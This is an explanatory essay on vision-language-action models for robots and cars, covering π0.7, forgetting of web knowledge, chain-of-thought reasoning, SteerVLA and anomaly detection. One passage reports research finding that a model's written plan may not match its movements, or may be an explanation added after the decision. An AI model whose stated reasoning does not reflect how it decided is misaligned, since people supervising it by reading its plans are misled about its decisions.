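Even a detailed sentence omits much about how the robot should move. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify where the gripper should hold the handle or how far to pull. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, can also receive a subgoal image, a picture of how the scene should look after the next step.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a model whose prompt has several parts. The prompt starts with the overall task, such as peeling vegetables, and the current subtask, such as picking up the peeler. Up to three subgoal images follow, which match the views from the robot's front and wrist cameras. Further labels specify how long the whole task should take, how well the robot should do it on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the current segment contains a mistake. The last label specifies whether the policy controls the joints directly or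 the position of the gripper.

The labels for speed, quality and mistakes let the model learn from bad examples without imitating them. Its training data include failed demonstrations and attempts by earlier models, along with videos of people and material from the web. When the robot runs, the software always requests a quality of 5 and no mistakes, and sets the speed to match the faster recordings of the task. These labels resemble the positive label in Recap but are more detailed. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality demonstrations kept improving the model when it trained with the labels, but could make it worse without them.

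The subgoal images come from a separate model, which the researchers call a world model. It started as BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to generate and edit images from web data. The researchers trained it further on robot recordings and videos of people, using the last frame of each subtask as the target image. Given the current camera images and a subtask, it now generates images of the expected result. General knowledge, such as what an open fridge looks like, can therefore guide the arm through images rather than words, even if the model has never controlled a robot opening that particular fridge.

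The low-level policy then only has to find a movement that leads from the current scene to the one in the picture. To prepare it for imperfect pictures, the researchers trained it on generated images as well as real frames from later in each recording. They also left out parts of the prompt at random and included subgoal images in only a quarter of the examples, so the policy can work with words, pictures or both.

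### What happens while the robot moves

The parts of the system run at different speeds. A high-level policy or a person supplies a subtask, and the world model generates pictures for it. The low-level policy then computes 50 small movements, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the policy computes more. Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, so the policy computes a new set of movements every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The policy also receives recent camera frames through MEM, so it can react to what has just happened.

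The world model generates new pictures when the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it hasn't. This takes 1.25 seconds on four powerful graphics processors, while the robot keeps moving. For about 60 steps after a correction, the policy may therefore have a new sentence but an old picture. The two conflict if the sentence is "take the spatula out of the oven" and the picture shows the spatula lying inside. Such a short conflict probably does little harm in a kitchen, but the robot might close the oven door before the new picture arrives.

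Subgoal images can also stay wrong, even with a new one every four seconds. The world model learned to show each subtask as completed, so for "open the drawer" it will probably generate an open drawer each time, even if the real one is jammed. The high-level policy has to recognize that the drawer isn't moving and choose a different subtask.

### Instructions that go against habit

A policy that has always done the same thing in a scene may keep doing it regardless of the instruction. This matters for recovery because a correction often requires the robot to depart from its usual behavior. For example, a robot that has put utensils into drawers thousands of times may do so again even when told to "leave them on the counter".

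Ai and colleagues tested this with two tasks that reversed what the robot did in the training data. In the training data for clearing tables, the robot puts trash in the trash can and dishes in a separate bin. In the test, it had to put seven dishes and utensils in the trash can and five pieces of trash in the dish bin. In the other task, it had to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, but the team had only collected data for moving food from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tasks, though the subgoal images were essential for the microwave task.

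The generated images also helped π0.7 follow unusual descriptions, such as a request to pick up the object it would use to eat soup, or the fruit on the largest plate. Even without the images, it did better than the earlier models on these requests, though all the models could handle simpler ones such as "pick up the spoon". To follow the soup request, the robot has to know what a spoon is for and use that knowledge to choose an object.

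The reversed tasks test obedience, though, and a robot with good judgment might not obey. Throwing away someone's plates makes no sense in an ordinary kitchen, and a sensible helper would at least ask whether the person meant it, but π0.7 earns a full score by doing it. The test shows that an instruction can override the robot's habits, which is necessary for accepting a correction. It doesn't show that the robot can recognize when its usual behavior is wrong, because the person supplied the unusual instruction.

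A more steerable robot also carries out bad commands more reliably. If the high-level policy outputs a command to put the spatulas in the oven, the world model may provide a clear picture of spatulas in an oven for the robot to follow. A less capable robot might have failed to open the door, which would have prevented the mistake. As low-level policies improve, it becomes more important to check plans before the robot carries them out.

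### Coaching a robot through an air fryer

Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked a robot running π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. Given only that request, the robot made a reasonable attempt and did part of the task after a few false starts, but didn't finish.

A person then talked π0.7 through the task. This included commands to grasp the handle with the left hand, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put it in and close the air fryer. With this coaching, π0.7 did much better. Coaching also worked for emptying an air fryer and for toasting a bagel, which involved turning a knob and fetching a plate from a cabinet. π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly with the same kind of help because they couldn't follow enough of the commands.

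After several coached attempts, the researchers trained a high-level policy on the person's commands, so nobody had to steer the arm to provide new data. The policy takes the camera images, the task and the earlier subtasks, and outputs the next subtask. On five tasks, including the air fryer, the bagel and the reversed microwave task, the robot then did about as well without a person as it had with live coaching.

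This resembles DAgger, except that the coach corrects the robot with sentences instead of movements. If the gripper misses the potato and the coach repeats the command or suggests another approach, the recording contains both the error and a response to it. Speaking is also much easier than demonstrating a movement with an arm. For semantic errors, a few sentences may be all the training data a person needs to provide.

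It is less clear how new the air-fryer task was. After a long search of the training data, Physical Intelligence found two of its own recordings of an air fryer's basket being pushed in or moved, and others from DROID, a public dataset. The company says these look quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that a DROID video shows an arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is very similar to loading a sweet potato.

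Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say for certain which tasks are new to a model with so much training data. They argue that generalization consists of recombining familiar skills, and that where each skill came from makes little practical difference. That is reasonable if the goal is to complete a task, such as cooking a sweet potato. The source of the skills matters more for predicting how a robot will handle a situation that nobody has recorded, because the data may not contain a close match.

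### Who supplies the words

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has trained on, but only about 60–80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. Recoveries will often be in the second group. Suppose taking a spatula out of an oven requires four unfamiliar steps, and each succeeds 80% of the time. The chance of completing all four is only 41%. If the robot notices each failure and can try that step once more with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 85%. Better steerability therefore doesn't remove the need to check each step, and an attempt that leaves the spatula out of reach may not allow another.

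The longer new tasks also worked well only after a person had supplied the steps. The trained high-level policy can repeat those steps and adapt them to what it sees, which is different from working out how to use an air fryer for the first time. If the basket jams and no coach has dealt with that before, the policy has no example of the instruction it needs. Physical Intelligence suggests that future models could "think through" possible ways to do a task, try one and revise the plan based on the result. The Decoder notes that π0.7 doesn't yet do this on its own.

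The experiments with Gemini came closer, since it detected without human help that the robot was reaching for a vegetable, chose a correction and found a wording that the policy could follow. But the instruction named the hammer, so reaching for anything else was clearly a mistake. A VLM that doesn't identify spatulas in an oven as a problem won't issue the command to take them out, even if the robot could follow it.

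## Keeping general knowledge inside the model that acts

A separate VLM can influence a robot only through commands that the low-level policy is able to follow. A single model might avoid this bottleneck. Every VLA starts as a VLM, so the network that moves the arm has already learned from the web what ovens and spatulas are for. That knowledge could shape the movements directly if it survived training on robot data, but much of it seems to disappear, or at least to become very hard to retrieve.

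### What copying rewards

Imitation learning compares the model's output with the action a person recorded, and adjusts the model to make that action more likely. If the model chooses among discrete actions, the penalty for one example is:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the recorded action)

This formula doesn't depend on whether the outcome makes sense or whether the model can still answer a question about ovens. If the people in the demonstrations always put spatulas in the drawer below the counter, a model can achieve a low loss by learning to reach for the handle below the counter, without representing what drawers are for.

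Rarely used knowledge is especially easy to lose. Suppose that knowing about ovens matters in one training example out of 10,000, where it raises the probability of the recorded action from 50% to 99%. This lowers the average training loss by about 0.00007. Raising the probability of every recorded action from 90% to 91% lowers it by 0.011, about 160 times as much. If the two compete for the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, then training will erase the knowledge about ovens while making grasps slightly better. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

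### RT-2 and knowledge from the web

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) was the first large demonstration that web knowledge could influence a robot's movements. It represented each action as eight whole numbers, which covered the gripper's movement, rotation and opening and whether to stop, so that a VLM could output actions in the same way as words. The training mix still included web images and text, with robot data making up between half and two thirds of the total.

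On familiar tasks, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, an earlier policy that didn't start from a VLM, and both succeeded more than 90% of the time. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials and RT-1 in 32%. Other instructions required knowledge that was missing from the robot data, such as which snack is healthy or which picture shows a heart. The better of two RT-2 versions followed 60% of these, and RT-1 followed 17%. RT-2 could also pick out the bag that was about to fall off a table, which is close to Levine's definition of common sense as a reasonable guess about what might happen.

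Most of the benefit came from starting with a VLM. On unfamiliar objects and scenes, a version with 5 billion parameters succeeded 9% of the time when trained from scratch, 42% when it started as a VLM and was then trained only on robot data, and 44% when it was then trained on both robot and web data. For the version with 55 billion parameters, keeping the web data raised success from 52% to 63%.

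The web data didn't teach RT-2 any new movements. It did poorly at wiping with a towel and at grasping objects by the handle. In another test, a smaller version correctly went to a pen and pushed it, but the pen rolled off the table. RT-2 used its general knowledge to decide which object to move and where. In the kitchen, that knowledge might help a robot choose a better place than the oven, but not free a stuck drawer.

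### What later models forget

More recent VLAs move much better than RT-2, but they have done poorly on tests of what they retain from the web. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared PaliGemma, a small VLM from Google, with two VLAs that Physical Intelligence built from it. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, PaliGemma scored 53.8%, π0-FAST 9.9% and π0.5 8.2%. On questions about the state of objects in robot scenes, PaliGemma scored 44.4% and π0.5 scored 8.8%, even though π0.5 had trained on language tasks as well as actions.

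*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an even larger drop. After training only on robot data, the VLM Qwen3-VL fell from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Mixing in an equal amount of question-answering data didn't prevent the damage.

Guessing would score about 50% on such a test, so a score near zero can't just mean that the model no longer recognizes objects. It has probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. π0.5's descriptions of images contained relevant fragments, such as "Kitchen pan", but not coherent sentences, so a model may retain some knowledge that it can no longer express.

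The losses are also uneven. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA with the VLM it came from and found large drops in nearly every subject, with the worst in traffic, arrows, public information and weather. Only knowledge of color was fully kept. The paper suggests that the model lost knowledge of subjects absent from the robot data but kept color because it helps a robot find the right object. This is what one would expect if training keeps whatever knowledge helps the model copy actions.

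Some evidence suggests that models can forget less than their drop in performance implies. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that VLAs trained on one robot task after another kept useful knowledge of the earlier tasks, even when they performed worse on them. However, this was knowledge of robot tasks rather than general knowledge about the world.

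Aissi and colleagues also tried to undo the damage. They subtracted the VLM's weights from the VLA's, broke the result into many components, and learned how much of each to keep, without retraining either model. The merged version of π0.5 scored 48.7% on VQAv2 and averaged about 90% on three sets of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 91% before merging. By contrast, a model made by simply averaging a VLM's and a VLA's weights couldn't complete any of the tasks. But these tests measured question answering and arm control separately, so a model could do well on both without using its answers to choose its movements.

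### Shielding the VLM during training

Part of the damage comes from the action expert, the module that generates smooth motion. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of attaching a new action expert to a trained VLM, called the backbone. Training sends gradients, the signals that determine how each weight changes, backward through the network. The expert's weights start out random, so it makes large errors at first. The resulting gradients also change the backbone, even though it didn't cause most of those errors.

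One result is that the robot follows instructions less closely. In an example from Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025), a robot told to put a spoon in the container for dishes picked up a piece of trash instead.

When Driess and colleagues froze the backbone so that nothing could change it, the robot scored 0% at folding shirts. The VLM had never trained on robot data, so its representations didn't contain what the expert needed to control an arm.

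Their own method, knowledge insulation, trains both parts at once on two versions of the same actions. The backbone learns to predict actions as tokens, the units in which it also reads and writes text. The expert learns to produce continuous movements from the backbone's representations. The combined loss is:

total loss = token loss + α × movement loss

The token loss penalizes the backbone for wrong predictions of words and action tokens. For the movement loss, the expert receives a recorded movement blended with random noise and predicts the difference between the noise and the movement. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, and α sets its weight. Since the token loss works for any text, the training data can also include web images with captions, questions about pictures, and descriptions of what a robot should do next.

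The expert uses the backbone's representations, but gradients from the expert don't flow back into the backbone. The movement loss therefore changes only the expert, and the backbone learns about movement from the action tokens. Because the two losses no longer affect the same weights, α can be 1. When the robot runs, the expert produces the movements without action tokens, which saves a lot of time. π0-FAST, which moves by predicting tokens, takes about 0.75 seconds to compute one second of movement.

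π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the new model to clear tables about as well, and π0-FAST took twice as long to finish the job. The new model did best at opening a drawer in an unfamiliar room, putting three objects inside and closing it. The others often couldn't open the drawer. Without the stopped gradient, the robot also had trouble following the instructions.

The evidence for the whole method is stronger than the evidence for the stopped gradient alone. In ten trials per policy on each task, the method's advantage over π0 was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001 for the drawer and 0.002 for shirts), but its advantage over a version without the stopped gradient was less certain (p = 0.049 and 0.083). With unfamiliar objects, keeping web data in training helped most, and stopping the gradient mattered mainly without web data. Driess and colleagues say that the robot still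 sometimes ignores instructions, probably because of correlations in the training data.

π0.5 used an earlier form of this method, so its poor score on VQAv2 may seem surprising. But insulation blocks only the gradients from the expert. The backbone still trains on action tokens and can lose knowledge that way. Driess and colleagues also measured what the robot did, not how well it answered questions, and a robot can pick up the right spoon with only a small part of what the VLM once represented.

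*Actions as Language* (2025) tries to remove the cause of the conflict by describing the robot's actions in ordinary language. This makes the robot data more like the text the VLM was trained on, so a small set of added weights is enough to learn from the data, and the original weights hardly change. The paper reports that in more than 800 experiments on real robots, the model kept its core abilities and could follow instructions in several languages.

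### Writing down the reasoning before moving

Even if general knowledge survives, the robot may not use it when it moves. One way to encourage the robot to use it is to have the model write down its reasoning first, so that the words become part of the input for the next action. In 2023, Brohan and colleagues trained a version of RT-2 to write a short plan before each action, and it chose a rock when it needed an improvised hammer.

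In 2024, Zawalski and colleagues developed the idea into embodied chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out a plan, the current subtask, the positions of objects and the next movement before it acts. Writing this text takes time, especially if it is long and repeated at every step. ECoT-Lite, a 2025 variant, uses written reasoning during training but skips it when the robot runs. According to *OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2026), skipping the reasoning makes the robot faster but lowers its performance and leaves it with no text for interacting with people.

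OneTwoVLA instead reasons only at some steps. At each step, the model first outputs one of two markers. One starts a passage of text describing the scene, the plan, what has happened so far and what to do next. The other starts an action based on the most recent text. Lin and colleagues trained the model to write new text when it finished a subtask, detected an error or needed a person's input. It acts without writing new text for most of a task, so it finished a cooking task about as quickly as π0, which doesn't reason in words.

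To teach OneTwoVLA to recover, the researchers recorded people correcting two kinds of failure. In the hotpot task, the gripper sometimes missed the handle of a strainer, and in the other task, a bottle of oil sometimes slipped while the robot was pouring. OneTwoVLA recovered from 8 of 10 errors, π0 from 8 of 14, and a system with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a separate high-level policy from 7 of 12. These differences could easily be due to chance. The separate VLM was clearly too slow, though. By the time it reported that the robot had lost the bottle, the arm was already in position to pour.

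A different experiment provides better evidence that general knowledge can guide the robot. Lin and colleagues used Gemini and an image generator to create 16,000 pictures of tabletops, with instructions and written reasoning but no robot actions. They trained one version of OneTwoVLA on these as well as on the robot data. They then tested four kinds of task that weren't in the robot data, with 20 trials each. The version trained on the pictures succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 10% for the version without them and 6% for π0. When asked for a cold cola, it opened the fridge to look for one. When asked for an empty plate, it first took the fruit off. It also used a stick to sweep distant objects within reach.

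The robot had practiced the individual movements, such as opening and picking up, but had learned from other data when to use them. It would need to do something similar at the jammed drawer. Because the model also writes new text after each finished subtask, it could reconsider after putting the first spoon in the oven, even if no movement had failed. But Lin and colleagues used hand-written rules to choose where reasoning occurs in the training data, and none of the recovery tests involved a movement that succeeded in the wrong place. The robot also has to stop for two or three seconds while it writes.

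### When the movement doesn't follow the plan

A robot can write a correct plan and then do something else. In one simulated task, a model wrote that it needed to pick up the soup, then grasped the cream cheese. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) call this a lack of faithfulness in embodied chain-of-thought. In one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures occurred because the robot's movements didn't follow them.

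Their remedy is to simulate several movements before choosing one. After the model writes the next step, it generates ten candidate action sequences for that step. A simulator predicts how each would end, and a VLM compares the predicted final image with the written step. The robot carries out the first sequence the VLM approves.

On familiar tasks, this raised the success rate to between 94% and 97%. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, the rate was only 45%, but still more than 17 points higher than the next-best method's. The method also helped with new combinations of familiar tasks, such as putting into a basket two objects that had never been put there together in training.

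Sampling works only if the policy sometimes gets the movement right. If each candidate has an independent 30% chance of carrying out the plan, at least one of ten will succeed 97% of the time. If each has a 2% chance, at least one will succeed only 18% of the time.

Wu and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, where a copy of the simulator could predict the results almost perfectly. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a digital twin, and either could miss that a drawer is jammed. The VLM also checks the movement only against the robot's own plan, so it can't catch a bad plan.

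Agreement between the plan and the movement doesn't prove that the plan caused the movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) gives the example of a car that writes that a fallen tree is blocking its lane and then changes lanes. If the tree was the reason, the car should stay in its lane when someone edits the tree out of the image.

They compared versions of a driving model from before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The later version often chose a better path even when its written reasoning was no better or was worse, so training had improved the driving partly independently of the written reasoning. The researchers then trained a second model to check whether each step of the reasoning fits the scene and the step before it, and rewarded the driving model for consistency. In scenes edited to include rare events, the resulting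 model responded to the changes 1.6 times as well as a leading model. But Foutter and colleagues point out that even perfectly consistent reasoning could be an explanation added to a decision the model had reached in some other way, so someone who supervises a robot by reading its plans may not learn how it made its decisions.

### Which thoughts help with the next movement

Written reasoning can also distract the policy, for example by listing objects on a table that have nothing to do with the task. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo et al., Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) presents a way to keep only the reasoning that helps predict the right action.

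They first have other models write several kinds of reasoning for each demonstration, such as a plan, a list of objects and the gripper's position. A VLA trains on random combinations of these. It learns both to write reasoning before acting and to explain a recorded action in hindsight. For each demonstration, it then proposes several explanations, and each gets a weight:

weight = probability of the reasoning and the action, given the scene / probability of the reasoning, given the scene and the action

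An explanation gets a high weight if it makes the recorded action likely and the model could plausibly have written it without knowing the action. The software picks one explanation at random, favoring those with high weights, and a new VLA trains on the results.

In one simulated test, the original model almost never listed only the objects that mattered for the task. After the selection, it did so more than a quarter of the time. In another test, the new model wrote about half as much and succeeded more often than a model that used every kind of reasoning. Ganai and colleagues report an overall gain of 28% in manipulation success and a 21% reduction in a measure of driving collisions.

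However, the method evaluates reasoning by how well it predicts what people did in the demonstrations. If no demonstration depends on whether the oven is hot, a remark that it might be hot doesn't help predict anyone's actions, so the method could remove the kind of thought a robot would need in an unfamiliar situation. Selecting reasoning this way brings back the problem with copying actions.

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside the network instead of in the text it writes. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, matched patterns of activity inside π0 and OpenVLA to words, and found some that corresponded to ideas such as speed and direction. When they strengthened these patterns, the robot's behavior changed accordingly, both in simulation and on a real arm. At least some concepts therefore remain connected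 to movement after robot training, and a model can act on them without writing anything. Training would be expected to preserve speed and direction, though, because they are useful for almost every movement. Looking for a pattern that means "this doesn't belong in an oven" would be a much harder test of whether general knowledge survives.

### Where physical common sense should come from

Researchers disagree about what a robot should learn from first. RT-2 and OneTwoVLA provide the best evidence for starting with web images and text. Without pretraining on them, RT-2 could do almost nothing in unfamiliar scenes, and training on 16,000 artificial pictures with written plans made OneTwoVLA far better at new tasks. But captions and still images contain little information about how things move. RT-2, for example, could identify a pen but could not push it without sending it off the table.

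Video might fill that gap, because a model that predicts what happens next in a video has to represent how pens roll and drawers slide. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, trained on more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the abstract features of missing parts instead of their pixels. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple pick-and-place movements in labs where it had not trained. It predicted the results of possible actions and chose those that led closest to a picture of the goal. World action models predict future video and the robot's actions together. But the tasks in the V-JEPA 2 tests were simple, and a video of someone opening a drawer doesn't record how hard they pulled.

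Levine argues that robot experience should come before human video. He told The Peterman Post that people can learn from a flight simulator because they already know what it represents. Similarly, someone who has salted food before can watch a cook pick up a salt shaker and remember "add salt" without working out the cook's muscle movements. A robot with enough experience of its own could make the same kind of connection.

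His evidence is a study by his colleague Suraj Nair and a researcher from Georgia Tech, who added videos of people to models that had already trained on robot data. Models that had trained on little robot data represented humans and robots separately, even when they were doing the same task, whereas models that had trained on a lot of data from many robots grouped the examples by task and hardly distinguished between a human hand and a gripper. Levine called the result "mind-blowing", because the original robot model hadn't trained on any human data.

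This is good evidence that robot data help a model use human video, but weaker evidence about common sense, since a model can represent a person and a robot folding a shirt in the same way without representing why anyone would fold it. Physical Intelligence's models also start from a VLM, so their robot experience comes after a lot of web data. Levine's argument is mainly about whether human video or robot data should come next.

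Levine also thinks the best form of reasoning depends on what the robot has to work out. Text works well for planning steps, such as opening the drawer before putting the silverware away. An image is better for working out where the arm should be, as with π0.7's subgoal images. He compares this to a rock climber picturing the reach to the next hold instead of describing the distance in centimeters.

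The kitchen robot would have needed both kinds of knowledge. The web has plenty of information about where people keep spoons, but experience with real drawers is probably a better guide to whether one is locked or just needs a harder pull. The results for the three approaches come from different robots and tasks, so they can't be compared directly. A more useful comparison would be to train the same model on the same data in different orders and test whether it takes the spatula out of the oven.

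## Driving systems that reason about unfamiliar road scenes

A robot that mistakenly puts spoons in an oven can take them back out, but a car's first mistake may be a crash, so the car has to guess well the first time. It also can't wait for a slow model to work out what to do, because the car and the traffic around it keep moving.

### What two seconds of thinking cost

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 56 meters in two seconds. If it brakes hard on a dry road, decelerating at 7 m/s², it needs about 55 meters to stop. Reasoning for two seconds before braking therefore roughly doubles the distance it needs.

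Suppose an overturned trailer comes into view 80 meters ahead of a car. If the car brakes hard at once, it stops about 25 meters short of the trailer. If it keeps its speed for two seconds while it reasons about the scene and then brakes hard, it hits the trailer at about 75 km/h. If it brakes gently during those two seconds, slowing by 3 meters per second each second, and then brakes hard, it hits the trailer at about 25 km/h, with roughly a ninth of the energy of the faster crash.

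This is also why it makes sense to slow down at Levine's fire truck before knowing what has happened. But slowing down can be dangerous too, because the driver behind may not expect it, and a car that braked for every odd shadow would cause accidents. At 30 km/h, a car travels only 17 meters in two seconds, so a slow model is less of a problem on a residential street than on a highway.

### SteerVLA

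*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which Levine co-authored, divides driving between a high-level and a low-level policy, much as Chen and colleagues did for a robot arm. The high-level policy receives an image from the front camera, a routing command such as "turn left in 50 m", and the car's speed and heading over the last six seconds. It first writes a short description of relevant road users, such as a red car one lane to the left, moving in the same direction at 6.1 meters per second. It then writes a detailed driving command, such as to accelerate cautiously and move slightly left to avoid a construction site.

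The low-level policy receives the image and the command, but not the description. It outputs two series of waypoints, one spaced a quarter of a second apart to set the speed and one spaced a meter apart to set the path. Conventional controllers turn these into steering, throttle and braking. Both policies started as the same small VLM, with about a billion parameters.

General knowledge should help with scenes like an accident blocking the road. If the car in front pulls into the oncoming lane to get past it, the high-level policy should infer that traffic in both directions is sharing that lane and instruct the low-level policy to start off slowly.

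Driving datasets rarely contain commands this detailed, so Gao and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write them. For recordings without labels, software draws the car's future path on the camera image, and Gemini labels the basic action, such as changing lanes to the left. Gemini then receives the car's speed and heading over the next few seconds and adds a description of how the car carried out the action. For example, "The car is continuing straight" might become a sentence about accelerating, then holding a steady speed while drifting slightly right. The simulated recordings used for the main tests already had basic labels, so they needed only the second step. The descriptions of other road users came from their recorded positions.

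The main tests used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for infractions. SteerVLA scored 90.71, 4.77 points more than SimLingo, the best earlier system. It succeeded on 162 routes and SimLingo on 147. That 15-route difference could be due to chance if the two systems had driven independent samples of routes, but both drove the same ones, which makes the comparison somewhat firmer.

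Gao and colleagues also picked out 11 scenario types they considered long-tail. On these 80 routes, the average rose 8.04 points, from 83.87 to 91.91, but the gain was very uneven.

| Long-tail scenario | Routes | SimLingo | SteerVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 10 | 62.7 | 96.5 |
| Blocked intersection | 5 | 76.9 | 100 |
| Traffic accident | 10 | 68.9 | 86.3 |
| Yielding to an emergency vehicle | 5 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
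| Illegally parked vehicle | 10 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Crossing vehicle runs a red light | 5 | 71.9 | 72.1 |
| Opening car door | 5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Roadside cyclist | 10 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Hard braking | 5 | 100 | 98.9 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 10 | 100 | 95.0 |

The first three rows account for 98% of the total gain. In all three, something blocks the way, and the car has to wait or find a way around it. SteerVLA did no better at sudden events, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. This makes sense if reasoning mainly helps with decisions that take some thought, although five or ten routes per type is very little evidence. The training data also came from the same simulator, so scenes that are rare on real roads may not have been rare in training.

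To find the source of the 4.77-point gain, Gao and colleagues trained a version with two policies that kept SimLingo's original commands. It scored 88.81, so splitting the system in two accounted for 2.87 points. More detailed commands and the written descriptions together added the other 1.90, but the researchers didn't test them separately. The split system also has a second VLM, so some of the 2.87 points may come from having a larger model.

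### A simulator that waits

SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds to respond on a single graphics processor. Gao and colleagues also report running it 20 times per second, with the low-level policy waiting for a new command each time. Both can be true only if the simulator's clock stops while the model computes, which they don't mention. Each simulated second would then take at least 50 seconds of computing.

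In these tests, then, the car's reasoning counts as instantaneous. On a real highway, the car would travel 70 meters before responding to an image. The scores are evidence that its decisions are good, but they don't show whether it would make them in time. For example, the car may have to wait for a gap in oncoming traffic to get around a construction zone. If it and an oncoming car are both traveling at 50 km/h, the distance between them shrinks by 70 meters in 2.51 seconds, by which time the gap may have closed.

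Gao and colleagues say they didn't try to make the system faster because they tested its driving only in simulation. To run 20 times per second on a real car, it would have to be about 50 times faster. The low-level policy could instead run continuously and get a new command every second or two, as Physical Intelligence's robots get new subtasks. But it would then have to drive with commands that no longer matched the scene, which the experiments didn't test.

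SteerVLA also has trouble recovering from its own mistakes. If it changes lanes too early or too aggressively, it can end up in a position that the expert drivers in its training data were rarely in, and it may not recover safely. Ross and colleagues analyzed this problem of accumulating errors, and the high-level policy's general knowledge evidently doesn't solve it.

### Three points on a map

BIRDriver, the system in *Bird's-Eye-View Informed Reasoning Driver* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), draws the scene as a map viewed from above, with its own car in orange, other vehicles in blue, and green lines showing where they have been over the last two seconds. From this one picture, a VLM with 3 billion parameters outputs at most three key points rather than a sentence. Each point gives a distance ahead, a distance to the side and a heading. PLUTO, a faster learned planner, then computes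 a path from the key points and its own data about the scene.

VLMs are poor at producing exact coordinates, so Wang and colleagues trained theirs on about 839,000 examples, including exercises in locating vehicles on the map, and gave extra weight to the leading digits of each number. The key points were still off by an average of 3.8 meters lengthwise and 1.1 meters sideways. A car 1.9 meters wide in a 3.5-meter lane has only 0.8 meters to spare on each side, so the planner can't simply drive through the points. To prepare the planner for these errors, they added errors of about the same size to the key points in its training data.

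On InterPlan, a simulated benchmark of rare scenes, BIRDriver scored 55.3 out of 100 and PLUTO alone scored 48.9. In one scene, a stalled vehicle blocked the lane, and the car had to wait for oncoming traffic before going around it. PLUTO alone failed, but BIRDriver's VLM first placed a key point behind the stalled vehicle, then placed points around the stalled vehicle once the oncoming one had passed. In ordinary driving, the VLM made little difference.

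In another test, the researchers reduced the VLM's guidance to the final point of the path. The score fell to 34.7, compared with 53.8 when the same VLM provided the usual key points. This was well below PLUTO's score without any VLM, so passing on too little of a good decision can be worse than passing on none of it.

The map also limits what the VLM can reason about. It has symbols for vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians, traffic lights, cones, roadblocks and construction signs, but it shows a fire truck as the same blue box as any other vehicle, and a police officer directing traffic as an ordinary pedestrian. The VLM therefore can't apply anything it may have learned about fire trucks or traffic police.

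Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the VLM is slow and leave its use in real cars to future work. They suggest, among other things, training a small model to recognize long-tail scenes so that the VLM needs to run only in those scenes.

### A quick alarm and a slower answer

Researchers had already built a similar system for drones, building on *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023). That paper used a language model to look for familiar objects in arrangements that might mislead a machine. For example, a car may stop for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, or for traffic lights on the back of a truck. The model reasoned step by step about which observed objects could cause such an error, and its conclusions generally agreed with human reasoning. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*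 (2025) later applied several newer models to real driving cases and reported qualitative results.

A language model that writes out its reasoning is too slow to check every image. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines a fast anomaly check, a slow language model and a controller that keeps the vehicle safe while the language model reasons.

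The fast check relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Before the vehicle sets off, the system computes embeddings for descriptions of ordinary scenes. While the vehicle is moving, it does the same for each new scene. In the simplest version:

anomaly score = −(similarity to the most similar ordinary scene)

The alarm goes off if a scene scores higher than 95% of ordinary scenes. Detecting the objects and computing the embedding took about 0.05 seconds on a small onboard computer. GPT-4 took almost 19 seconds to write out its reasoning over an internet connection, during which a car at 100 km/h would travel more than half a kilometer.

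The alarm starts the language model, which decides whether the vehicle can continue or should use one of several prepared fallbacks. A delivery drone, for example, might land in a field instead of on its usual pad.

Meanwhile, the controller plans a path to the destination and a path to each fallback. The fallback paths must all begin with the same K steps, where K is the longest the language model may take to answer:

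first K steps to fallback A = first K steps to fallback B

After an alarm, the vehicle follows this shared stretch so that it can still reach any of the fallbacks when the answer arrives. No rule requires it to slow down, but it usually does, because a slower vehicle can still reach more places. For a car, the fallbacks might be stopping in its lane and pulling onto the shoulder, and the shared stretch might be gentle braking.

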